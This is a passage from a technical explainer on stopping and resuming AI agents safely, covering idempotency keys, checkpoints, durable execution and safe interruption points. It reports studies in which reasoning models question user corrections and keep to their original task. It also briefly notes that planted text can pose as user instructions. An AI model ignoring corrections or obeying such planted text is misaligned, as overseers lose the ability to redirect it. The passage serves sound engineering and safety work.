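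The guarantee that *STRATUS* never makes things worse applies only between batches. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. An operator who halted everything at 18 would leave the system worse off than if the agent had never started. Halting only the repairing agent and letting the undo agent run would return the severity to 12. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that not every change can be undone perfectly, especially where outside systems are involved.

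### Actions with no known compensation

The three designs differ most in how they handle actions that have no compensation. If RAC can't find a compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which has no "unprint". They argue that raising an error at every such command would disrupt ordinary work. They describe the assumption as a simplification and suggest that a later version could ask the user, or have a model judge whether the tool has side effects.

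But the most harmful actions often have no compensation either. Suppose RAC oversees the billing move, the agent closes the old account, and the emails then fail permanently. RAC rolls back by refunding the customers, cancelling the new billing, deleting the records and closing the new account. If it has found no tool that reopens the old account, it treats the closure as harmless and leaves the account closed. The firm then has no billing provider, which is worse than anything a plain halt would have caused.

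*STRATUS* does the opposite by default. It rejects an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. That suits repair work, but it would block step 4 of the billing move, and the firm would keep paying for two accounts.

Tallam's rule of explicit authorisation fits this task better. The agent could do steps 1 to 3 on its own and then ask a person to approve closing the old account. The approval should also go into the recovery log as the point of no return, so that a program that later reads the log resends the emails and keeps the new billing.

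## Retrying an interrupted action without doing it twice

Suppose a recovery program finds a charge in its log with no recorded result. As with any call interrupted in flight, the charge may or may not have gone through, and the program has to find out which before it can safely finish the job or undo it. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article by the payments company Stripe, gives the example of a connection that breaks midway through an exchange, so the caller doesn't know whether it is safe to try again.

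### At most once, at least once and exactly once

Engineers distinguish three guarantees about a request:

- **At-most-once:** the caller sends the request once and never repeats it. Nothing happens twice, but if the request gets lost, nothing happens at all.
- **At-least-once:** the caller repeats the request until it receives a reply. The action happens eventually, perhaps several times.
- **Exactly-once:** the action happens one time, whatever gets lost.

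No caller can guarantee exactly-once *delivery* over a network that loses messages, for much the same reason that the two generals problem has no solution. If the caller gets no reply and resends the request, the request is delivered twice if only the reply was lost. If the caller doesn't resend it, the request is never delivered if the request itself was lost. The caller can't tell these cases apart, so any rule it follows fails in one of them.

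A retried request can have an exactly-once *effect* if the receiver recognises repeats. The caller resends the request until it gets a reply, and the receiver acts only on the first copy. For example, if a payment request arrives five times, the receiver charges the customer only once.

Without that help, the risk of duplicates grows quickly with the number of calls. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding without returning a reply, and repeats every call that gets no reply. It will duplicate at least one action in about 18 per cent of runs (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 100 calls, the figure is 63 per cent. An agent that never retries avoids duplicates, but every lost request leaves a step undone.

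Some requests are naturally idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Restoring an old balance from a database log is one example. But even an idempotent request can do harm if it is repeated late. Suppose an agent sets a customer's plan to "basic", the reply gets lost, and the customer upgrades to "premium" an hour later. When the agent resumes and repeats its request, it cancels the upgrade.

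### How an idempotency key works

For other requests, the usual solution is an idempotency key, the label that lets a receiver recognise a repeat. It works as follows:

1. The caller creates a key, usually a long random string, for one intended action.
2. It saves the key and the request in permanent storage.
3. It sends the request with the key attached.
4. The server looks up the key. If the key is new, the server marks it as in progress and carries out the action.
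5. The server stores the result with the key and replies.
6. If no reply arrives, the caller sends the same request with the same key. The server finds the stored result and returns it without acting again.

The caller has to save the key before it sends the request. If somebody kills an agent after it sends a charge but before it saves the key, the restarted agent has to create a new key, and the server will treat the retry as a new charge. Saving first does no harm if somebody kills the agent before it sends the request, because the retry is then the first attempt.

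If the server crashes after charging the card but before storing the result, a retry could charge the card again. The server can avoid this by making the change and storing the result in one atomic transaction, if both are in its own database. A billing provider that asks a card network to move the money makes a call that can also be interrupted, so it needs an idempotency key for that call or a reliable way to check whether the payment went through.

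*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a research system whose servers keep records of completed requests so that a retry doesn't repeat the change. Each client numbers its requests, and the client's identity and the request number together serve as the record's key. The server saves the result in the same atomic step as the change itself. When the system moves data to another machine, it moves the records too, so the new machine can still recognize a retry. Servers delete a record once the client confirms that it received the reply or stops renewing its lease, a registration that lapses unless renewed. All this added only 0.53 microseconds to a write that took 13.5. However, the lease suits programs that retry within moments. If a manager kills an agent on Friday and somebody restarts it on Monday, a system like RIFL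 will already have deleted the records needed to recognize its retries.

### Simultaneous requests, changed contents and expired keys

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a common format for these keys. The current version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is still a draft, dated 22 October 2026. It covers how a server should handle awkward cases.

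An agent restarted after an interruption may retry a request that the server is still working on. The server should refuse such a retry with error 409, "Conflict". The agent has nothing to correct and can try again later.

If a request reuses a key with different contents, the server should refuse it with error 422. To detect this, the server can store a fingerprint of the original request, such as a checksum of all or part of it. The draft tells callers to correct the request before retrying. An agent might respond by making up a new key, and the server would then accept the request and perhaps charge the customer twice.

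Keys also expire. Under the draft, each service sets its own expiry period and should publish it. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its API may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats any request with that key as new. An agent paused over a weekend could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still charge a customer twice. The newer version recognises repeats for 30 days, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*.

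Stripe's two versions also handle retries differently after a failure. The older one returns the saved response even if it was an internal error, so repeating the request with the same key produces the same error. A new key would trigger a new attempt, but might repeat whatever part of the work had succeeded. The newer version tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response. This is more useful to a recovery program, which needs to get the step finished.

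The IETF's work hasn't yet produced uniform behaviour. Jena and colleagues list several payment companies that use a header called Idempotency-Key, while PayPal uses a different name and Square puts the key in the body of the request. They warn that a caller can't assume an unfamiliar server supports idempotency keys. A server that ignores the key may still accept the request without returning an error, so the agent would retry without knowing that the action could happen twice.

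### Asking what happened before retrying

If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the agent can check whether the first request succeeded before it retries. For example, it might search for a charge with a certain order number, provided that it included the number in the original request and the service allows searches by order number.

A caller that finds the charge doesn't need to retry, but one that finds nothing and retries immediately can still create a duplicate. The original request may be waiting in a queue and go through a minute after the search. The search results may also be out of date. Stripe notes that lists in its newer interface are "eventually consistent" by default, meaning that a new item may take a while to appear. Before retrying, the caller should wait longer than the original request could plausibly remain pending, though that time may be unknown.

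If the outcome of a call stays unclear, somebody has to look into it. Zhang's Agent libOS marks such calls as unknown instead of repeating them, and can flag the task as needing attention.

Asking whether the charge exists, rather than retrying it, is also the right choice when an operator wants to abandon the task. Retrying with the original key would prevent a second charge, but it would make the *first* charge if the original request had never arrived. A recovery program should therefore use an idempotent retry only when it is trying to complete the task.

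### What changes when a language model writes the request

Keys work best when the caller resends exactly the same request. An ordinary program can do this easily, but a language model that resumes a task may rewrite the request and word it differently. It might label a payment "March subscription" before an interruption and "Subscription for March" afterwards. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this can happen even with the model's randomness set to zero, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output.

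If the software makes the key from the text of the request, a reworded retry gets a different key. If the model generates a random key each time, the keys differ even when the wording is the same. Either way, the server treats the retry as a new request and carries it out.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference, completes the transfer and then crashes. Its software returns it to a state saved just before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment. It makes up a new reference, and the bank sends Bob another $500.

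Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of returning an agent to a saved state, using Claude Code running a Qwen model and a simulated bank that rejected repeated payment references. All 10 runs that restored a saved state made a duplicate payment, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found user reports or official warnings of such problems for every one, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. None of the 12 enforced a guarantee, at the point where the agent calls its tools, that each action would take effect exactly once.

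Ten runs of one set-up show that the problem is real, but not how often it occurs in practice. The failure depends less on language models than the paper suggests. An ordinary program that creates its random reference after its last save would also create a new one when it restarts. With a language model, the rest of the request may change too, so saving the reference alone isn't enough.

The paper's proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a second, smaller model would check each new call against the record. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the purpose matches, ACRFence would return the recorded reply without calling the service. If it differs, ACRFence would block the call,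 show the agent the earlier one and require an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.

Zheng and colleagues didn't build ACRFence, so their results support their account of the problem but don't show that ACRFence solves it. The second model could mistake a deliberate second payment to Bob for a repeat, or let a reworded repeat through. ACRFence also has nothing to return if the reply to the original call never arrived, as is the case with an in-flight call. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) puts its own repair in the same category, but that repair is part of the software that saves and reloads an agent's state.

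Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem with single-use approvals. When an agent returns to an earlier state, a manager's used permission to delete one customer's data reappears, and somebody could use it to delete another customer's data. In two tests, a service that checked only whether the permission was genuine accepted it again both times. A service that kept its own list of used permissions rejected every reuse, so the dependable record was the receiver's, as with payments.

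### Tying the key to the step or to the text

Software that runs an agent can make a key from the request's text or its place in the plan. The table compares what happens when an agent restarts without knowing that its original payment went through. It assumes the server checks for changed contents.

| After the restart | Key made from the text | Key tied to the step |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewords the note on the payment | New key, so the customer pays twice | Same key, so the server rejects the changed request |
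| The model changes the amount from $30 to $35 | New key, so the customer pays $65 | Same key, so the server rejects the changed request |
| The plan includes a second, identical payment on purpose | Same key, so the second payment never happens | Different key, so both payments go through |
| The model rewrites the plan, and the payment moves from step 3 to step 4 | Same key if the text is unchanged, so the customer pays once | New key, so the customer pays twice |

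Keys tied to the step do better in the first three rows. A rejection is a nuisance, but it does less harm than a second payment and alerts somebody to the problem. The last row shows a weakness, because agents often revise their plans. The software can avoid it by naming the step's purpose in the key instead of its position, for example "billing move, first payment, customer 4711". Somebody still has to decide what counts as the same purpose, but they can do so before anything goes wrong.

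A simpler solution for a call that was in flight is to keep the model from rewriting it. The software saves the exact request along with its key, and after a restart it resends that request before calling the model. The model then continues with the outcome in its context. This works only if the saved request is stored outside the state that a restore rewinds.

### Hints and cancellation in the Model Context Protocol

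Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider can label it with hints, two of which are relevant to retries. The idempotent hint means that calling the tool again with the same arguments has no further effect. The destructive hint means that the tool may destroy or overwrite something rather than only add to it. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the cautious default is to treat a tool without hints as destructive and not idempotent. The project adds that many providers leave the hints out and that client software varies in how strictly it follows the defaults.

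Both hints cover less than an interrupted agent needs. The idempotent hint applies only to repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't cover a call that the model has reworded. The destructive hint doesn't indicate whether anyone can undo an action. A provider could reasonably label emailing 10,000 customers non-destructive, but nobody can recall the emails.

A hint can also be wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires client software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, because the protocol does not make a tool behave as labelled. The project advises using hints for things like confirmation prompts and relying on enforceable controls for safety.

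The protocol also lets a client cancel a request in progress. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. The client should disregard any response that still arrives. Following these rules discards the information that a recovery program needs. If the payment went through just before the cancellation arrived, the server may send no response confirming it, and the client is supposed to ignore any confirmation it does receive.

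A server can't always stop a tool promptly. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for Ruby programmers, the software doesn't force a tool to end. A long-running tool has to keep checking for a cancellation, and the server suppresses the reply when the cancelled tool eventually returns. A tool that never checks could complete a charge that the operator believes was cancelled.

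Killing an agent's process can cancel its tool calls. For tools reached over the web, the client cancels a call by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A tool may therefore be told to stop, perhaps partway through its work, when nobody meant to cancel it.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 version removed the option to reconnect after a broken connection and collect a missed reply. A client must now send the request again with a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise a repeat.

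A standard field for idempotency keys would solve this, but the protocol doesn't have one. In March 2026, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a demonstration written after discussions in the project's financial services group, added such a field to one of the protocol's software kits. A maintainer closed it the same day because the kit can't include fields that the specification lacks, and explained that the project had deferred idempotency keys to a later proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The project's roadmap, updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), doesn't list them among its priorities for the next version, due in March 2027, though it leaves room for unlisted work.

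The Model Context Protocol's optional Tasks extension helps with long jobs. The protocol's documentation specifies that the server generates an ID for each job, which the client can use to check its progress. But a client that loses the first reply won't have the ID. An idempotency key avoids this problem because the caller has it before sending the request. For now, a tool's provider can accept a key as an ordinary argument. The software around the agent should then fill it in, since a model might write a different key after a restart.

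### Charging the first payment once

Step 3 of the billing move charges a first payment, say $30, through the new provider and so starts the new monthly billing. Suppose that the provider supports idempotency keys for 24 hours and treats the charge and the start of billing as one request. The agent decides that it is time to charge, but an ordinary program handles the request:

1. The program creates a key and writes it to a log outside the agent, with the exact request, the time and the purpose.
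2. It sends the request, and somebody kills the agent's whole process before the reply arrives.
3. A recovery program finds a request in the log with no result. It also looks up why the agent was stopped.

If the firm still wants the move and the key is less than 24 hours old, the recovery program resends the saved request with the same key. If the original charge succeeded, the provider returns the stored result. If the original request never arrived, the provider charges the card for the first time. Error 409 means the original is still running, so the program waits and tries again. Error 422 means the request has changed, so the program flags it for a person to investigate and does not create a new key. Once the program confirms that the charge succeeded, it records the result and lets the agent continue to step 4.

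If the firm has changed its mind, the recovery program checks with the provider whether the charge exists, without resending anything. If the charge exists, the program refunds the $30 and cancels the new billing, using a new key for each request because these requests could also be interrupted. If it finds no charge, it waits and checks again before closing the new account, in case the original request is still queued.

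If the key has expired, the recovery program has to check first whether the original action went through, even if the firm wants to continue. If that remains unclear, the program should leave both accounts open and refer the question to a person.

This procedure ensures that the new provider takes the first payment at most once, but the old provider keeps charging customers until someone suspends its billing or the agent completes step 4.

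## Checkpoints and resuming from them

To restart an interrupted agent, the new process needs the plan, the files and whatever the agent had learned before it stopped. A checkpoint is a saved copy of this state that the agent can resume from or return to.

A checkpoint can hold the conversation, the files, the running processes (including their memory), and the agent's position in its plan. Few systems save all four. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and sorted them by what a restore brings back. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and task progress but not the files. Coding agents such as Cline and Hermes save project files but not running processes. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, saves a sandbox's whole disk and memory, but not anything the agent's own software keeps outside the sandbox.

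LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every round of steps. By default, CrewAI saves one when a whole task is complete, so an agent killed near the end of a long task has to start that task again.

### Saved parts that disagree

Suppose an agent patches a security hole in a file, tests the patch and notes in its conversation that the tests passed. A restore then brings back accurate copies of both, but the conversation is from after the test and the file is from before the patch. The agent may now submit the vulnerable file because the conversation records the work as done.

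A checkpoint is consistent if it never includes a result without its cause. If the saved conversation includes the result of testing a patched file, the saved files must include the patch. The same applies to running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that a running program holds open files and keeps in memory what it has read from the disk. If a restore rewinds only the disk, the program keeps using file contents that are no longer there.

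Wu, Li and colleagues measured how often such problems occur. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the work that followed it. They counted a mismatch only if it could affect the outcome of the task.

| System | The checkpoint left out state the agent needed | Saved parts disagreed | Repeating the work gave a different result |
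|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 66% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 79% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Many of these hazards might not have caused harm. The comparison also slightly favors E2B, because it has no automatic schedule and the researchers chose to save after every tool call. The pattern still makes sense. Saving the files as well as the conversation leaves less missing, but the two may not match after a restore. Cline lets the user restore either one alone, and Hermes restores the files but rewinds only the latest turn of the conversation. Saving the whole machine at one instant avoids both missing state and mismatches inside the sandbox.

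### Saving before an effect leaves the system

Suppose an agent emails a customer to promise a refund, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint saved before it decided on the refund. It may now decide against the refund, with no record that it already promised the customer one.

Research on crash recovery, which Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues surveyed in 2002, includes the output-commit rule. Before a system releases output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. An agent should therefore save its conversation, its decision and the exact message before it sends an email. It needn't do this before editing a file in its sandbox, provided the file will roll back with everything else. The rule adds a short wait before each external effect.

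The rule preserves the decision to send a message, but it doesn't establish whether the message went out. Wu, Li and colleagues tested two simple orderings on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. One version acted and then saved its progress, while the other saved the action as complete before acting. The researchers caused a failure between the two operations and resumed from the latest checkpoint. The first version went wrong in 90 cases and the second in 93, either repeating an action or skipping one that had never happened.

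These figures show that the order alone gives almost no protection, but they don't measure how often agents go wrong in practice, because every failure came at the worst possible moment. The second version also saved a false record, because it marked the payment as made before making it. Logging the request first and the result later, as was done for the first payment, avoids that.

### Recording results and replaying the program

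Durable execution builds this kind of record into the software that runs a program. Temporal and Restate both offer it. If an ordinary program handles the billing move, it works roughly like this:

1. The program opens the new account, and the software writes the account number to a permanent log.
2. The program copies the customer records, and the software logs that the copy is complete.
3. The computer crashes.
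4. A new process starts the same program again from its first line, with the same input.
5. When the program asks to open an account, the software finds the logged account number and returns it without opening another. It skips the copying in the same way.
6. The program reaches the first charge, which has no logged result, and carries on from there.

Nobody had to save the program's memory, because running the code again with the same results rebuilds it.

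This works only if the code is deterministic, meaning that it makes the same choices whenever it gets the same inputs and results. Suppose the program charges customers if it is before 6 p.m. and otherwise waits until morning. It reads the clock at 5:55, makes a charge, logs the result and crashes. When it is replayed at 6:05, it takes the branch that waits, but the next entry in the log is a charge. At best, the software detects the mismatch and stops with an error. Logging the clock reading as its own step prevents this, because the replay then uses 5:55 too. Changing the program between the crash and the replay can cause the same kind of mismatch.

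The same solution works for a language model, although a model is far less predictable than a clock. The software treats each call to the model as a step and logs the reply. The code around the model can be deterministic. It sends the conversation, runs the tool named in the reply, adds the result and repeats. If the agent crashes after 40 model calls, the replay reads 40 replies from the log and reaches the same point without calling the model. If the crash came before the software logged the 41st reply, the model has to answer again and may give a different reply, which is harmless because nothing had acted on the lost one. Losing the result of a tool call is more serious because repeating the call may repeat its effect.

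Repeating a lost step can also replace a failing result with a passing one. In an example from Wu, Li and colleagues, an agent checks new software with a random selection of tests. The tests find a defect, but the agent crashes before recording it. After restarting, the agent draws a different selection of tests, misses the defect and releases the software. Logging the selection before running the tests would prevent this.

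Durable execution also helps with deliberate stops. In Restate's system, cancelling a task raises an error at the program's next logged step and also cancels any subtasks. The program can catch the error and run its cleanup as further logged steps. Restate suggests using this when a user sends a coding agent a new instruction while it is working. The software cancels the current task, waits for the cleanup to finish, and then starts a new task with the updated conversation.

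### What coding agents restore

Coding agents offer simpler checkpoints, mainly to let users undo work they don't like. The table compares the checkpoints in Anthropic's Claude Code with those described in VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, GitHub's guide to rolling back changes in Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* and Cursor's documentation.

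| Tool | What a restore brings back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes by shell commands, most edits by subagents, linked files, remote systems |
| VS Code | Affected project files and the conversation | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments, outside services |
| Copilot CLI | The conversation and, if the user wants, files that Copilot changed | Files over 10 MB; all files from a turn that changed more than 500 |
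| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the tool call that was about to run | Anything outside the project |
| Replit | Project files, installed packages, the conversation and, if the user wants, the development database | The live database, which has a separate restore procedure |
| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | Changes made by hand |

OpenAI's Codex was behind the others in the spring. In April, *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex had no built-in undo, after a short-lived experimental version had caused more problems than it solved. Vaughan advised users to rely on Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code.

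If a checkpoint doesn't track changes made by shell commands, restoring it can leave unwanted files behind. Suppose an agent edits a file with its editing tool and then renames it with a shell command. Restoring the checkpoint could bring back the original file under its old name and leave the edited copy under the new one.

Some restore options can also leave the code inconsistent with the conversation or the database. A Claude Code user can restore the code alone, which is useful for keeping a discussion of why an approach failed, but the conversation may then describe tests of code that no longer exists. Replit's rollbacks leave the database unchanged by default, so the older code may not work if the agent has reorganised the database. Gemini CLI comes closest to saving the agent's position in its plan, since it proposes the interrupted tool call again and lets the user run, change or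 ignore it, but its checkpoints are off by default.

GitHub's guide contradicts itself about what happens to a user's own edits. The main text says a restore skips any file the user has changed since Copilot last wrote to it. A warning on the same page says a restore reverts the whole workspace, including manual edits, and deletes new files. The difference matters to anyone who has just fixed an agent's mistakes by hand, because a restore could erase those fixes.

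### The cost of saving a whole sandbox

Saving everything in the sandbox would close most of these gaps, but it has been slow. Dong and colleagues measured about 1.07 seconds to save an E2B sandbox and 0.42 seconds to restore it, compared with 0.84 and 0.64 seconds for a rival, CubeSandbox. Copying the files, restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore.

*DeltaBox* saves only what has changed. In tests, about 12 per cent of the memory and 0.005 per cent of the file data changed between one step and the next. To save the files, *DeltaBox* freezes the current layer of the disk and puts an empty layer on top for later changes. To save the processes, it makes a frozen duplicate by copy-on-write, as branches do. A restore switches the files back before starting a copy of the frozen process, so the process never reads files from the wrong moment. Network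 connections to the model stay outside the frozen process, because a copy couldn't safely share them.

*DeltaBox* takes about 11 milliseconds to save and about 2 to restore, or 9 if the frozen duplicate is no longer in memory. An agent that makes 300 tool calls and saves after each would spend more than five minutes saving with E2B and about three seconds with *DeltaBox*. Those three seconds needn't delay the agent, because *DeltaBox* saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply. *Planarian*, by Guo and colleagues, does the same, taking its snapshots between tool calls.

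Dong and colleagues built *DeltaBox* for agents that try many alternatives and backtrack constantly. A half-second restore is fast enough for an agent that somebody stops once a day, so for interruption the lower overhead of saving matters more than faster restores. A simpler method may be enough for many coding tasks. *RippleCP* (2026) archives the project files and the conversation, but not running processes. Saving took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring took 9.7, with about 14 MB per checkpoint.

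### Returning to a world that has moved on

As *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out, even a consistent checkpoint may contain a document that has since failed a check, or a plan based on assumptions that no longer hold. The newest checkpoint is therefore not always the right one to restore.

Suppose somebody stops the billing agent on Friday evening, after it has started the new billing but before it has closed the old account. On Saturday an employee notices the double billing, refunds the affected customers and suspends the new provider's schedule. On Monday somebody resumes the agent from Friday's checkpoint. The agent still plans to close the old account, which is now the only one collecting money.

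Idempotency keys wouldn't help here, because closing the account doesn't repeat an earlier action. Checking that the checkpoint is consistent wouldn't help either. The agent's information was correct on Friday, but the employee's repair has since made it dangerous to act on.

Ordinary wording can go out of date as well. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in their agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when or where somebody read them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If the billing agent's notes include "charge everyone due today", the instruction refers to different customers on Monday, so the notes should give the date.

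Permissions change too. An employee may have left, or a manager may have withdrawn the agent's access because of what it did on Friday. In Zhang's Agent libOS, an agent started from a checkpoint gets only the checkpoint's permissions that are still valid, so restoring an old state can't bring back withdrawn access.

*Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) sets out an order for recovery: restore a consistent state, reconcile it with results already on record, shut out obsolete attempts, and only then continue. For an agent that works with outside services, a fuller procedure might be:

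1. **Shut out the old run.** A process that seemed dead may only have lost its connection. The software that sends the agent's requests should give each run a number and refuse requests from any run but the latest.
2. **Restore and check.** The files, the conversation and the log should come from the same moment. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark in which agents continue from a checkpoint taken just after an error, compares tool outputs, database values and file fingerprints with the saved ones before the model may act.
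3. **Re-read.** The recovery program looks up the present state of everything the next steps depend on. In the billing move, that means both accounts, both billing schedules, recent refunds, the agent's permissions and the reason for the stop.
4. **Reconcile.** It compares what it finds with the log, settles any calls whose outcome is unknown, and lists changes that the agent didn't make. Here it would find the refunds and the suspended schedule.
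5. **Choose again.** The agent, or a person, decides whether the old plan still makes sense. The employee's repair suggests that the firm may no longer want the move, so somebody should ask before going further.
6. **Act, checking once more before any step that nobody can reverse.** The facts from step 3 may be an hour old by the time the agent is ready to close the account.

Re-reading takes time, and most of it is probably unnecessary after a pause of a few seconds, but after a weekend the delay is minor compared with the harm of closing the wrong account.

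### How models handle news partway through a task

Step 5 depends on the model taking in facts that contradict its own earlier conversation. Experiments on redirected models suggest that this is unreliable.

*When Users Change Their Mind* tested agents on 165 tasks on imitation websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The researchers first ran each agent without interruption and counted its actions. They then repeated the run and inserted a user message after 60 per cent of that number, keeping any changes the agent had already made to the website. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request within 30 further actions in about 55 per cent of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 did so in about 23 per cent. Agents that adapted mostly did so within ten actions of the message.

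In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the message, but it left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. The successful agent changed the field and recalculated the route. The billing agent would make the same mistake as the agent in the failed run if it read about Saturday's repair but still closed the old account.

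Comparing the success rates shows whether agents used the message, not how much the interruption hurt their performance, because the uninterrupted agents never received the extra requirement. In the tests with added requirements, only one to five tasks per model succeeded without the message and failed with it. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they were still thinking. They let open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can download and run, begin on mathematics and programming problems. They then cut in at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through the reasoning, in one of three ways:

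- **Ordering the model to answer at once.** Later stops generally gave better answers, as one would hope. After an early stop on a hard problem, however, the answer could be ten times its usual length, because the model carried on reasoning inside it, sometimes in the comments of its program code.
- **Asking it to hurry.** Models coped on easy problems. On hard ones they sometimes gave up reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by as much as 30 per cent.
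- **Correcting the problem.** Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. About 80 per cent of the new errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, where the model questions the correction and keeps to the original problem.

Continuing still usually took less work than starting again, which supports resuming. The models were fairly small and used no tools, so none of these interruptions left anything half done in the outside world.

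The researchers reduced the model's self-doubt by adding a few sentences, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the correction came from the user. This removed the self-doubt on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on the harder ones and on programming. It is also risky for agents that read web pages and emails, where some doubt about a sudden change of instructions is useful because an attacker can plant text that looks like a message from the user. A recovery program can query both billing providers itself and add their replies to the conversation as fresh tool results, so that the model doesn't have to take anyone's word for what happened. It can also refuse to close the old account while the new billing is suspended, whatever the model decides.

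## Choosing safe interruption points

A recovery program has less to repair if the agent stopped at a good moment. A safe interruption point is a moment in a task at which stopping leaves an acceptable partial state for as long as the stop may last. It has to pass three tests:

- **Rules:** the state breaks no rule that ought to hold while the agent is at rest, such as "exactly one provider bills each customer". (Programmers call such rules invariants. A program may have to break them briefly while it works.)
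- **Calls:** no tool call is in flight.
- **Duration:** the state stays acceptable until somebody resumes the task or cleans up.

In the billing move, stopping after step 1 passes all three tests. Stopping after step 2 passes if the pause lasts a weekend, but perhaps not if it lasts a quarter. Stopping during step 3, while the charge is still being processed, fails the second test. Stopping right after step 3 fails the first, because two providers then bill the same customers. The state after step 4 is tolerable for only a few hours.

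### A lock held overnight

The easiest test to forget is duration, since a point that is safe for a short pause may be unsafe for a long one. Suppose an agent is correcting the stock figures in a shop's database. It locks the stock table so that nobody can sell from it, finishes one batch of corrections and is about to start the next. The figures are consistent and no call is in progress. If an operator pauses the agent here for five seconds, customers at the checkout wait five seconds, but if the operator pauses it at 6 p.m. and leaves it until 8 a.m., the table stays locked and the shop can't sell anything overnight.

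The agent could release the lock between batches, when the figures are consistent. It could also lock the table with a lease that it has to keep renewing, so that other programs can use the table once the lease expires, even if the agent has stopped running. But if the lease expires halfway through a batch, those programs can read half-corrected figures unless the database undoes the batch.

LangGraph lets a programmer pause an agent to ask for a person's approval. According to LangChain, which develops LangGraph, the software then waits indefinitely. The pause therefore has to come at a point where the state will stay valid for weeks, or the software needs a deadline after which it backs out.

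### Thread.stop and cancellation points

Early versions of the programming language Java had a command, Thread.stop, that let one part of a program stop another at any instant. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and shares memory with them.

Suppose a thread in an airline's program is moving a passenger from seat 12A to seat 14C. It locks the seating plan and removes her from 12A, but then another thread stops it by calling Thread.stop. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains that Thread.stop raised an error inside the stopped thread, which released all the thread's locks as it passed up through the program. The seating plan is now unlocked and the passenger has no seat. The other threads get no warning, and the problem may go unnoticed for hours or days, perhaps until she reaches the gate.

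Holding a lock overnight makes everyone else wait, but releasing it halfway through a change lets them read damaged data.

OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, considers it impractical for a programmer to catch the error and repair the data, because the error could arise almost anywhere in the code and a second one could arrive during the repair. It recommends instead that one thread set a variable, which the other checks regularly so that it can finish in an orderly way. A thread that never checks the variable won't stop, and OpenJDK acknowledges that no remedy works in general. Java's developers have discouraged the use of Thread.stop since 1998, and OpenJDK's *Release Note* records the method's removal from version 26.

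POSIX threads, the standard kind on Unix systems, have the check built in. By default, the system holds back a cancellation request until the thread next calls a function known as a cancellation point, according to Linux man-pages' *pthread_setcancelstate(3)*. Many of these functions wait for something, such as input. The programmer can also register clean-up handlers, which are pieces of code that run on cancellation, for example to release a lock.

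A programmer can instead choose asynchronous cancellation, which may stop the thread at any moment. Clean-up handlers then lose most of their usefulness, because a handler can't detect whether the thread was about to take a lock, held it or had already released it. The manual recommends this setting for almost nothing except threads that only calculate.

A cancellation point can be an unsafe place to interrupt a thread. If the airline's thread read a file after emptying seat 12A, it could be cancelled during the read, leaving the passenger without a seat. The programmer can prevent this by disabling cancellation for the whole change. The manual warns against doing so for long periods, or around an operation that may wait for a long time, because the thread can't respond to cancellation requests while cancellation is disabled.

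### Grace periods

Operating systems and cluster managers put a time limit on requests to stop. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, follows a sequence that Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes:

1. An operator asks Kubernetes to remove a program, which starts a grace period of 30 seconds by default.
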